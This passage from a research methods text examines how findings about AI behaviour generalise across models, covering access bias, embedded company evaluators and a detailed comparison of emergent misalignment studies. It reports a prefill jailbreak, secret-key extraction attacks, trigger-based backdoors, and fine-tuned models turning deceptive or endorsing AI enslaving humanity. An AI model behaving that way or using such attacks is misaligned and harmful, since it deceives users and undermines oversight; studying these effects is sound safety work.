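| Random seed | The same training run, repeated with new seeds | Repeats are expensive for large models |

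The feature that a study proposes as the shared core no longer counts as a rival explanation in this list. If the claim is that training on people's ratings makes models back down, post-training is the hypothesis and the other five rows are rivals. The study still needs the comparison in the post-training row, because it has to test models without that training to find out whether the training makes any difference.

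Researchers can sometimes use existing models to test the architecture row. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, compared Olmo 3 7B with Olmo Hybrid 7B, which have similar data and training recipes. Olmo 3 is a transformer, which uses attention to look back at earlier text. The hybrid mixes attention with recurrent layers, which update a running summary of the text as they process it. The hybrid was better at predicting most kinds of words, especially nouns, verbs and other content words, while the transformer was better at closing brackets in artificial tests. A finding about how models track brackets might therefore apply only to transformers. Because Li and Merrill compared only one released model of each design, chance differences between training runs could explain some of the smaller gaps.

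A random seed sets a model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees its training data. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark scores varied greatly across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters. Much of the variation remained when only the starting parameters changed. A modest difference between two developers' models may therefore be due entirely to their seeds.

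The data row is harder to test because most developers do not publish their training text. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) presents a training method that had worked on Qwen models, but those models might already have seen the test questions. The paper therefore also tries the method on an OLMo-2 model, whose training data are public, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 30% to 37%. This is better evidence than a result from another model with closed data, although someone still has to search the public data for the questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* checks for prior exposure more directly by testing whether models can complete test questions from a fragment. Training on wrong rewards made Qwen models better at this but did not help the Llama and OLMo models.

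A difference between developers' models usually needs a second, narrower comparison. After the first results, random rewards seemed to work because of something about Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) then compared two versions of one OLMo-2 model, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, after training on 5 billion more tokens (word fragments) in the next phase. Both versions received the same sample answers and the same random rewards. The later version gained more on average, though its results also varied more. At least part of the difference therefore depends on what a model has already learned, which can differ between versions of the same developer's model.

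### Controlled training runs and released models

In a controlled training run, researchers train models themselves and change one factor at a time, so when a result differs between two runs, they know which factor they changed. The largest such set here is DataDecide, for which Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 text collections, 14 model sizes and three seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) focuses on seeds, repeating the training of five small models nine times each.

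Released models seldom allow this because, as Magnusson and colleagues point out, they differ in data, training method and design all at once. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these factors statistically across 92 open models. Their predictions of performance improved by 3% to 28% when they included other design choices as well as size and amount of training text. They also found that models trained on a larger share of web text tended to be less truthful. But developers who use more web text may also differ in other ways, so this correlation does not show that web text was the cause.

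The drawback of controlled runs is that their models are small. The DataDecide models stop at a billion parameters and the new PolyPythias runs at 410 million, far below the models most people use. A sensible study uses released models to test whether a finding holds at realistic scale across models that differ in many ways, and controlled runs to help explain why it holds or where it fails.

### How often papers claim too much

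Published claims often extend beyond the models tested. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, December 2025) reports an audit of 72 papers on language models and computer security, published at eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Some of the papers studied attacks on language models, and others used the models for tasks such as finding flaws in software. Fifteen researchers checked the papers for nine kinds of mistake. Each paper had two independent reviewers, who then discussed their disagreements, and a larger group settled the hardest cases.

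One of the nine mistakes, the "surrogate fallacy", is extending a finding to untested models without enough evidence. For example, researchers might test an attack only on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, then claim that it works on GPT models. The team found this mistake in 34 of the 72 papers (47%). It was present throughout 14 papers, in parts of 19, and likely in one more. Only five of the 34 discussed the problem.

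The 47% is a rough figure. Reviewers looked for explicit claims but marked very vague ones, such as a general statement about what "LLMs" cannot do, as partial cases. They also agreed less about this mistake than about any of the other eight, scoring 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The share falls to 19% if we count only the papers in which the mistake ran throughout. The audit does not establish how many of the unsupported claims were false.

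Still, when Evertz and colleagues ran the same set of attacks on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate was 4.6% on the earlier version and 16.1% on the later one. They advise authors to limit their claims to the models tested, unless the sample was diverse and representative. This is sound advice for reporting results, but people often need a conclusion about an untested model. An explicit conditional claim, with its grade and its defeaters, lets researchers propose a wider conclusion without presenting it as already shown.

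### A sample specification

Suppose a researcher has seen one assistant abandon correct answers when users object, and wants to know whether a developer's next assistant will do the same. The researcher might specify the test as follows. The result is that a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one more often after an objection than after a neutral request to check, across 500 factual questions in English and five wordings of the objection. The proposed core is post-training on people's ratings of answers. The claim is that, other things equal, assistants with this core usually show the result and never show the reverse. It does not cover the size of the effect or its internal cause. Possible defeaters are an instruction to stand firm, access to a search engine, and later training that rewards models for keeping correct answers. The ensemble will contain assistants from five developers,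 including one that learned from different example conversations, three sizes from one family, and a matched transformer and hybrid. It will also contain one small pretrained model that the researcher post-trains with and without ratings, using three seeds for each. The claim fails if half or more of the assistants with the core and no listed defeater show no effect, or if any one of them clearly shows the reverse. If the small model backs down just as often without ratings, the researcher will look for a different core.

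## Which models researchers can study, and the bias this brings

Researchers can download some models and do what they like with them, but they can only send messages to other models. They usually cannot reach a company's newest models until it releases them. Most studies therefore rely on a convenience ensemble, a set of models chosen because they are available rather than by a sampling rule. This is a problem if the missing models differ from the available ones in the behaviour the researchers want to measure.

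### Levels of access

The kind of access a researcher has limits the findings they can test.

| Access | What a researcher can do | What this allows them to test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | Type messages and read the replies, usually with little control over the version or its hidden instructions | Whether a behaviour can occur in the product people use |
| Programming interface (API) | Send thousands of prompts automatically, and often choose the version and its instructions | How often a behaviour occurs, and how wording affects it |
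| Fine-tuning service | Upload examples on which the developer trains a private copy | How the behaviour responds to further training |
| Downloadable weights | Run, inspect, alter and retrain the model | Internal causes, and the effects of training methods of the researcher's choice |
| Weights with data and checkpoints | Also search the training text, and test copies saved during training (checkpoints) | Where a behaviour came from and when it appeared |
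| Staff-like access inside a developer | Study unreleased models, training records and internal monitoring, on the developer's terms | Behaviour during training and internal use |

Many models that people call open come without their training data. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, separates models with public weights, such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, from those that also come with training data and code, such as Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM and Marin. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, because the company releases much, but not all, of their data. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. A researcher who wants to rule out shared pretraining data as the cause of a finding may therefore have to use less prominent models.

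Access can also change the result of a test. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tried an attack in which the researcher writes the opening words of the model's answer, as though the model had already begun to help with a harmful request. Users of an ordinary chat window can't do this, but anyone with the weights can, as can users of several commercial APIs. On Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, the attack raised the rate of unsafe responses from 0.6% to 96.5%. Someone who could only chat with that model might have concluded that it almost never complied with harmful requests.

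A higher level of access does not always include everything a lower one allows. An evaluator inside a company may see an unreleased model's private reasoning but have no permission to retrain the model or publish the results. A student with a downloaded Llama model can retrain it and publish the results, but learns nothing directly about the company's newest system.

### Which models published studies use

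The models in published papers are hard to count exactly because many papers don't fully identify them. Evertz and colleagues audited 72 security papers and found that 53 gave too little detail throughout to identify the model used, and another nine gave too little in part. A paper might name GPT-4 without saying which version, or name an open-weight model without saying whether the researchers had compressed it, so a tally of names would count different systems as one.

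Two large safety audits give some idea of which models researchers choose. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and no closed ones. The largest they name has 72 billion parameters. They looked for variety and included models from Europe, China, the Middle East, India, Korea and Japan. Li and colleagues tested 32 open-weight models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, and eight commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. At least 53 of the 61 entries across the two audits are open-weight models.

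An average over such an ensemble depends heavily on which models it includes. Al Hasan and Biswas measured how often models refuse harmless requests and found rates from 0.26% to 40.7%. The five models whose scores they list side by side average 12.5%, or 5.4% without Airavata, an Indian model. Neither figure estimates the rate for AI models in general, because the five are not a random sample of a larger population.

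### The direction of each bias

Cost pushes researchers towards small models. Al Hasan and Biswas collected 7.1 million responses, or about 340,000 per model. That would cost $3,400 per model at a cent per response, but $340,000 if each response were a long agent task that cost a dollar. A study of small models will tend to overstate weaknesses that stronger models no longer have, and to understate behaviour that takes skill, such as keeping up a deception over many steps.

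Evertz and colleagues found some evidence of the first tendency. They gave models a secret key and tried 16 kinds of attack to extract it. The attacks succeeded 8% to 10% of the time against two versions of GPT-4, and about 1% of the time or less against three versions of the later GPT-4o. OpenAI's models changed in many ways between these versions, so greater ability may not explain the improvement.

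Researchers also save money by compressing models, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits. In the same experiment, and with the same software, compressing Llama 3.1 8B to 2 bits per parameter raised the success rate from 21% to 32%, while compressing Llama 2 7B lowered it from 6% to 2%. Compression can therefore bias a result in either direction, so a study that needs it should test at least one model both compressed and uncompressed.

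Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which adds to the bias towards weaker models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out on 4 November. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

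How far open-weight models lag depends on the ability measured. Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry estimates 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A study that uses only open-weight models will therefore describe an older state of the art if it tests hacking than if it tests general ability.

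These figures also make the literature look more current than it is, because researchers often test models that are far behind the best open-weight ones. Al Hasan and Biswas's 2026 audit, for example, includes Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. Models with equal scores can also behave differently. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but different companies trained them, and one model may flatter users or resist correction far more than the other.

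Companies also keep stronger models private for a time. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer. If a company fixes or abandons models that misbehave in its own tests, a study of released models will also understate how often misbehaviour arises in development.

This matters most for harm that can happen before release. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release come too late. By then, a misaligned model could already have done damage inside the company, for instance by tampering with its successor's training.

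When a company withdraws old versions of a model, others may be unable to check results obtained with them. Evertz and colleagues repeated a published experiment on detecting hateful tweets. The original paper named its model only as GPT-4, so they tried three versions that OpenAI still offered. The method caught 82% of the hateful tweets with the oldest version, but only 41% and 62% with the two newer ones. If OpenAI had already withdrawn the oldest, Evertz and colleagues would have seen only the two worse results. Withdrawals can also bias results in the other direction. If a company withdraws the versions with the worst faults, tests of the remaining ones will make its models look better than they were as a group.

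Terms of use may also restrict tests. A company might forbid customers to train other models on its model's answers, or close the account of someone who sends thousands of harmful prompts. It can't enforce such limits in the same way on a model that runs on the researcher's own computer. Researchers may therefore attack open-weight models harder than closed ones, and a comparison that ignores this will make the closed models look safer than they are.

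Finally, researchers are more likely to write up a striking result, and to do so quickly. Suppose 40 teams each test a different model and 10 find an effect. If eight of those 10 publish, but only six of the other 30 do, eight of the 14 published results will be positive. The effect will appear to occur in 57% of models when the true figure is 25%. In the random-reward experiments, for example, a team that had tested only Llama models would have had little to report. The bias usually exaggerates how common an effect is, but it can reverse once a finding is famous and a failure to reproduce it becomes the striking result.

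### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, two leading developers began to let some outsiders study what they do not release. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require some redactions in their reports but cannot veto them (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic says it cannot publish everything itself because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

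In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR was still free to share its broadest conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose the redactions, and it lists which important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't check whether they would have drawn the same conclusions from it.

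OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November 2026, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the staff responsible, depending on the assessment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them.

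Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six-week pilot is not comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests. Transluce will study at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about it, so the pilot will not add to the public evidence about that model. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

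NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors have narrow scopes and cannot read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

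A developer that controls access to its models could make them look safer by refusing the requests that worry it most. Some access terms guard against this. For example, Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research's statement that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Redactions made to protect trade secrets could hide reassuring evidence as easily as alarming evidence, so it is hard to guess which way they bias the published results.

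Robustness analysis is also harder because evaluators study different questions at different companies. METR's published assessment at Anthropic concerned the speed of AI research, while at OpenAI it will examine misbehaviour in one large training run. Such studies may be valuable individually, but they do not apply the same test to several models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closer to doing this. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and METR ran its own evaluations on what they shared. The report could include only the non-public information that the companies approved.

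### What twelve tests show about twenty models

Suppose a researcher wants to know how common an effect is among 20 models but can test only 12, and three of those show it. Estimating the rate for all 20 as 3/12, or 25%, assumes that the eight untested models resemble the 12 tested ones. They may not, because models that can be tested may differ systematically from those that can't.

Without that assumption, the researcher can still set limits. If none of the eight shows the effect, the true share is 3/20, or 15%. If all of them do, it is 11/20, or 55%. In general, where N is the number of models, k the number that showed the effect and m the number untested,

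k/N ≤ true share ≤ (k + m)/N

The distance between the limits is m/N, here 40 percentage points, whatever the tests find. Gaining access to four more models would halve it, but running more prompts on the same 12 would not narrow it. A standard confidence interval would not include this uncertainty, because it accounts for chance variation in random sampling and the researcher did not choose the 12 models at random.

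Three positive results establish that the effect can occur, provided the test works, but not that it occurs in most of the 20 models, since the bounds allow a share above or below half. To establish that most of the models show the effect, the researcher would have needed at least 11 positive results out of 12, and to refute it, two or fewer.

Assumptions can narrow the range, and they should be explicit:

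| Assumption about the eight untested models | Number showing the effect | Share of all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 8 | 15% to 55% |
| The effect is between half and twice as common as in the tested models | 1 to 4 | 20% to 35% |
| It is at least as common, because it takes ability and the untested models are more capable | 2 to 8 | 25% to 55% |
| It is no more common, because more capable models have outgrown it | 0 to 2 | 15% to 25% |

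The last two rows use the same test results, but 25% is the lowest possible share in one and the highest in the other. A researcher who knows which way the selection works can therefore tell which bound applies without testing another model.

The calculation counts every model equally. A researcher who wants to know how often users meet the behaviour should instead weight each model by its share of conversations. If the eight untested models handled 70% of all conversations, the limits would be 70 percentage points apart, and the researcher could learn very little from the 12 tests about what most people experience.

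### Remedies and their limits

Researchers can reduce some of these biases by fixing a selection rule before testing any models. For example, they might take the newest assistant from every developer whose models exceed a certain score on a named index on a given date. Such a rule stops them from dropping models that don't fit the finding or adding ones they expect to show the effect. The EMERGE benchmark for emergent misalignment also uses a rule to select its models. If researchers publish the rule in advance and promise to report every result, they also reduce publication bias.

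A rule for choosing models does not give researchers access to them, however. According to Mozilla, on 1 September 2026 the four highest-scoring models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open. An outside team could have studied the internal mechanisms of at most four of these eight, which would have left the bounds at least 50 points apart. The team could add "with open weights" to the rule and cover all of that smaller population, but it would then have to limit its conclusion to open-weight models.

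Studies should also list the models they left out and give the reason for each, such as cost, lack of access, a legal restriction or the model's withdrawal. The reasons help readers judge the direction of the bias. A model that was too expensive is probably large, and a developer that refused a particular test may have expected a bad result. Transluce has similarly promised to report which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected Transluce's conclusions. But outsiders can't list private models they have never heard of, so for a claim about every model in existence, they don't know N and can't calculate the bounds.

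Even with a complete list, bounds are often too wide to settle a question, and they apply only to the models on the list. A future model is an extreme case of missing data, because nobody can test it yet.

Developers could narrow the bounds by running tests for outside researchers. A researcher would send the same prompts and scoring rules to several companies, which would run them on their unreleased models and return the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have set a partial precedent by testing each other's models. VentureBeat, a technology news site, quotes Anthropic's view that no single team can explore every useful way to design such tests.

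The researcher would have to trust each company to run the test properly, on the agreed version, and to report a bad result. A company that has seen the questions could also train its next model on them, deliberately or not. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) already sees this problem in the alignment benchmarks that companies report, because it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. Evaluators who already work inside a company could help by keeping the questions secret until the day of the test and watching the run. They would need permission to publish each model's result, but Transluce's current terms rule this out for OpenAI's internal-only models.

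## Running the same test on every model: the case of emergent misalignment

Researchers have to give every model in an ensemble the same test, and small differences in how they do this can change the answer. Research on emergent misalignment illustrates the problem. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after someone fine-tunes an AI model on a narrow task (fine-tuning means training it further on a small set of examples). Two large studies tested for it in 2026. One found a consistent effect in only two of 12 open-weight models, and larger effects in larger models. The other found some effect in seven of eight models, and no clear relation to size.

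### The original finding

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's 2026 summary, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humanity, and others recommended violence.

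An earlier version of the work, *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), describes a control in which the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not become misaligned, so training on flawed code is not enough by itself. The effect seems to depend on the assistant giving flawed code to someone who didn't ask for it.

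The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was only 6% on the 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues saw emergent misalignment in several models, most strongly in GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Other teams then produced it by training models on bad medical, legal and financial advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reviews this literature and describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) reports misalignment rates of 39% to 51% even in a small Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, trained on three kinds of harmful advice.

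Exceptions appeared early. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but about 42% after training on bad medical advice. Each team used its own data, models and settings, so nobody could combine the reports to find out how common the effect was.

### A consistent effect in two of twelve models

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI GPT-OSS families. They fine-tuned the open-weight models using LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. One copy of each model was trained on insecure code and another on secure code, and both runs were repeated with a second random seed.

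The test consisted of 240 unfinished sentences, 30 for each of eight kinds of misalignment, such as deception and power-seeking. One asked what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down and shooting them. Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the results from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. The effect is then

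effect = average score after secure code − average score after insecure code

A positive number means that insecure code did more harm than ordinary fine-tuning on code.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | +3.06* | +4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | +1.02* | +1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | +0.99 | +2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | +1.34 | +2.29* |
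| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | +0.34 | +1.00* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | +0.33 | −0.37* |
| Six others | 4 to 120 | −1.46 to +0.29 | −0.48 to +0.35 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein call an effect consistent if it is significant and positive with both seeds. Only the first two models show a consistent effect. One of the other six has no result for the second seed.

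The count depends heavily on this definition. A study using only the first seed would have reported the effect in two of 12 models, and one using only the second seed would have reported it in five of 11. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed significance on the first seed with an effect of 0.99, while Qwen3-235B passed easily with 1.02. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a larger average effect than Qwen3-235B but did not qualify. Counting models with an average effect of at least one point would instead give four.

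Larger models tended to show larger effects. Across the 12 open-weight models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and effect was 0.67, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a threshold at around 200 billion parameters, but they acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o could account for the whole correlation. The data for GPT-4o are also uncertain, because its size of 200 billion parameters is an outside estimate and the paper gives two values for its effect, 2.38 points and the equivalent of 1.34.

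The original finding replicated in GPT-4o, though the effect was smaller. On the eight original questions, 7.5% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code.

The length of training mattered too. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the open-weight models during training and found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before becoming misaligned. In the seven runs with a significant positive effect, the last copy without a significant effect had learned 93% of the task on average. DeepSeek-V3.1 still showed no significant effect after eight of the 40 steps, whereas one run of its base version still showed none after 36. A much shorter training run might have produced no effect in any model.

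In a final repeat of the experiment, training on reckless medical advice made all 12 open-weight models misaligned, and the correlation with model size rose to 0.90. Some of this misalignment may be the trained behaviour itself, because the test includes sentences about human safety. Seven of the 12 models also got worse on a separate test of truthfulness, which is further from the training data.

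### Eight models and thirteen datasets

Domingues and colleagues built the EMERGE benchmark to make such studies easier to compare. They chose half of their models by a rule fixed in advance, taking the newest dense assistant with 4 to 70 billion parameters from each of four open-weight families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral). A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, which makes the effects of adapters hard to compare. They added four older Qwen and Gemma models to widen the range of sizes. The rule included only families in which someone had already demonstrated emergent misalignment, so the ensemble may overstate how common it is.

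They fine-tuned each model once on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 fine-tuned models. The datasets included insecure code, false mathematics, and bad advice on subjects such as medicine, law and cars. The test had 3,202 items covering eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. To avoid counting the trained behaviour itself, they removed items on the same subject as the training data, so a model trained on bad medical advice got no medical questions.

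For each behaviour, they compared the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The shift is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model now misbehaves every time. Dividing the increase by the largest increase possible can change how the models rank. The deception rate rose by 27 percentage points from 58% in Ministral-3-14B, and by 35 points from 40% in Gemma-3-12B. Ministral has the larger shift, 0.64 against 0.59, because its rate had less room to rise. The raw difference is a better measure of how many extra lies users will encounter.

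| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average shift | Change in capability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 | 0.565 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.306 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.236 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 0.220 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 0.217 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 0.197 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 0.079 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 0.001 | +0.2 |

The shift has no clear relation to model size. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the two is about −0.12.

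The benchmark also picks up differences that a single score can miss. Domingues and colleagues also gave all 104 fine-tuned models the eight original questions. Between pairs of models with identical misalignment rates on those questions, the largest difference in any one behaviour was typically 0.28, about four times what sampling noise would produce. Two models can therefore score the same even if one has become more deceptive and the other more prejudiced.

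### Why the two studies differ

| | Schreiber and Goldstein | Domingues and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | Insecure code, then medical advice | 13 datasets, including both |
| Open-weight models | 12, from 4 to 671 billion parameters | 8, from 4 to 70 billion |
| Seeds | Two | One |
| Outcome | One alignment score | Rates of eight behaviours |
| Comparison | The same model trained on secure code | The same model before fine-tuning |
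| Judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini |
| Threshold | A significant difference with both seeds | None for the average shift |

The fine-tuning data probably explain most of the disagreement about how common the effect is. Both studies tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It showed no consistent effect after training on insecure code in the first study, but had the second-largest average shift in the second, where insecure code was only one of 13 datasets. The studies' results are much closer for insecure code alone. After that training, the eight EMERGE models gave misaligned answers to the original eight questions at an average rate that rounds to 0.00. The training did shift discrimination by 0.18, but the original questions did not detect this effect.

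The choice of test can matter as much as the choice of model. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment with GPT-4o, insecure code lowered the score by 23 percentage points on a deception test, 13 on their alignment test and 6.5 on the 48 original questions. On a test of refusing harmful requests, it changed the score by only one point. A team that used only the refusal test could reasonably have concluded that GPT-4o did not become misaligned.

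The studies hardly overlap at the model sizes that seem to matter. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects starting at 235 billion parameters, but EMERGE tested models only up to 70 billion. EMERGE therefore cannot refute the idea that very large models are more susceptible to insecure code. Its results do count against a general rule that small models are safe, as does Haseeb and Tahir's result at 3 billion parameters.

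The baselines also differ. Schreiber and Goldstein subtract the secure-code model's result, which removes any general effect of fine-tuning on code. EMERGE subtracts the original model's result, so the shift it reports will include any harm that comes from training on code of any kind.

The judges and scoring thresholds seem to matter less, at least for how the models rank. Domingues and colleagues recalculated their results with 15 combinations of thresholds, and no model moved more than one place in the ranking. Their two judges also ranked the eight models identically. Schreiber and Goldstein compared their judge with a second one on only 100 completions, so we don't know whether another judge would have found a consistent effect in the same two models.

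### A null result that may come from the method

Qwen3.8-27B looks like a clear exception, because its average misalignment rate barely changed, from 13.5% before fine-tuning to 13.7% afterwards. But we should ask whether the model learned the narrow behaviour at all before counting this result against the finding.

Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B's architecture may explain why it did not. Like Olmo Hybrid, the model combines two kinds of layer: 16 of its 64 layers use attention, and the other 48 are recurrent. The LoRA adapter changed the attention parts of the 16 layers and the MLP in all 64, but it did not change the part of the 48 recurrent layers that combines information across the text. The recipe was nominally the same for every model, but it modified less of this one.

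A narrow behaviour can't spread in a model that hasn't learned it. Two of the datasets can be used to check whether training worked, because they teach behaviours that EMERGE also measures. Training on hallucinated answers shifted the hallucination rate by 0.83 in Qwen3-8B and 0.995 in Ministral, but by 0.000 in Qwen3.8-27B. Training on sycophantic answers shifted sycophancy by 0.46 in Qwen3-8B and by −0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. The check is coarse, since it uses only 23 hallucination questions and 71 sycophancy questions, all on subjects absent from the training data.

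The explanation from architecture is plausible but unproven. The adapter changed every layer in some way, and Domingues and colleagues report that training converged. Gemma-4-31B also barely learned the two trained behaviours, with shifts of 0.01 and 0.05, so something other than the hybrid design may be responsible. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Qwen3.5-27B, an earlier model of the same size, on insecure code, and it became misaligned. Qwen models of this generation and size therefore aren't generally immune, but the comparison is only partial because both the model and the method were different. A better test would train all the weights of Qwen3.8-27B, confirm that it had learned the narrow task, and then run EMERGE again.

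The null result for Qwen3.8-27B is a counterexample to the claim that this LoRA recipe makes models misaligned, which is useful to know for anyone planning to use the recipe on that model. But it provides almost no evidence about whether models that learn a narrow harmful behaviour also misbehave more broadly. Researchers should decide before the test how much of the narrow behaviour a model must learn for its result to count. Otherwise they could dismiss every exception as a failure of training.

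A null result can also occur because the test fails to bring out a behaviour the model has. In the original work, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and the models seemed aligned without it. Schreiber and Goldstein found something similar when they stopped training Qwen3-235B early. The model passed their ordinary test, but when they added instructions that encouraged bad behaviour, 43% to 48% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 21% to 27% for the copy trained on secure code and 52% to 53% for the fully trained one.

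### Flaws that more models would not reveal

A shared flaw can lie in the fine-tuning data as well as in the test. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found such a flaw in one of their own experiments in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on good financial advice, then on risky advice again. The first round made the model misaligned, as expected. In the second round, about 40 good examples seemed to realign it, and it stayed aligned even through the third.

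This looked like a quick and lasting remedy until Rao and colleagues noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is more fragile than earlier work implied. Their experiment supports this mainly for claims about curing the effect, since they did reproduce the effect itself. They also tested only one model, but running the uncorrected data on 20 models might well have shown an apparent cure in every one.

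The format of the training data also matters. Li and colleagues changed the form of training sets while keeping their content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into a Python function that returned the same advice. The change reduced misalignment in every combination of model and dataset they tried, by 52.5% on average. This may help explain why insecure code affects fewer models than bad advice does. The test questions look like requests for advice, so advice data are closer to them in both form and content.

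Adding a few random tokens to the end of the eight original questions changed the average score for misaligned answers by at least 50 points out of 100 between the mildest and worst versions. A study that asks only a few questions, each worded one way, may therefore find differences between models that would disappear with another wording.

### Rules for comparable measurement

These experiments suggest six rules for any test that intervenes on several models.

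1. Measure each model before the intervention. Before any fine-tuning, the sycophancy rate in EMERGE was 6% for Gemma-4-31B and 48% for Gemma-3-4B. A study that looked only at the final rates would blame the fine-tuning for much of this difference. It is worth reporting the raw change alongside any adjusted one, because the two can rank models differently.

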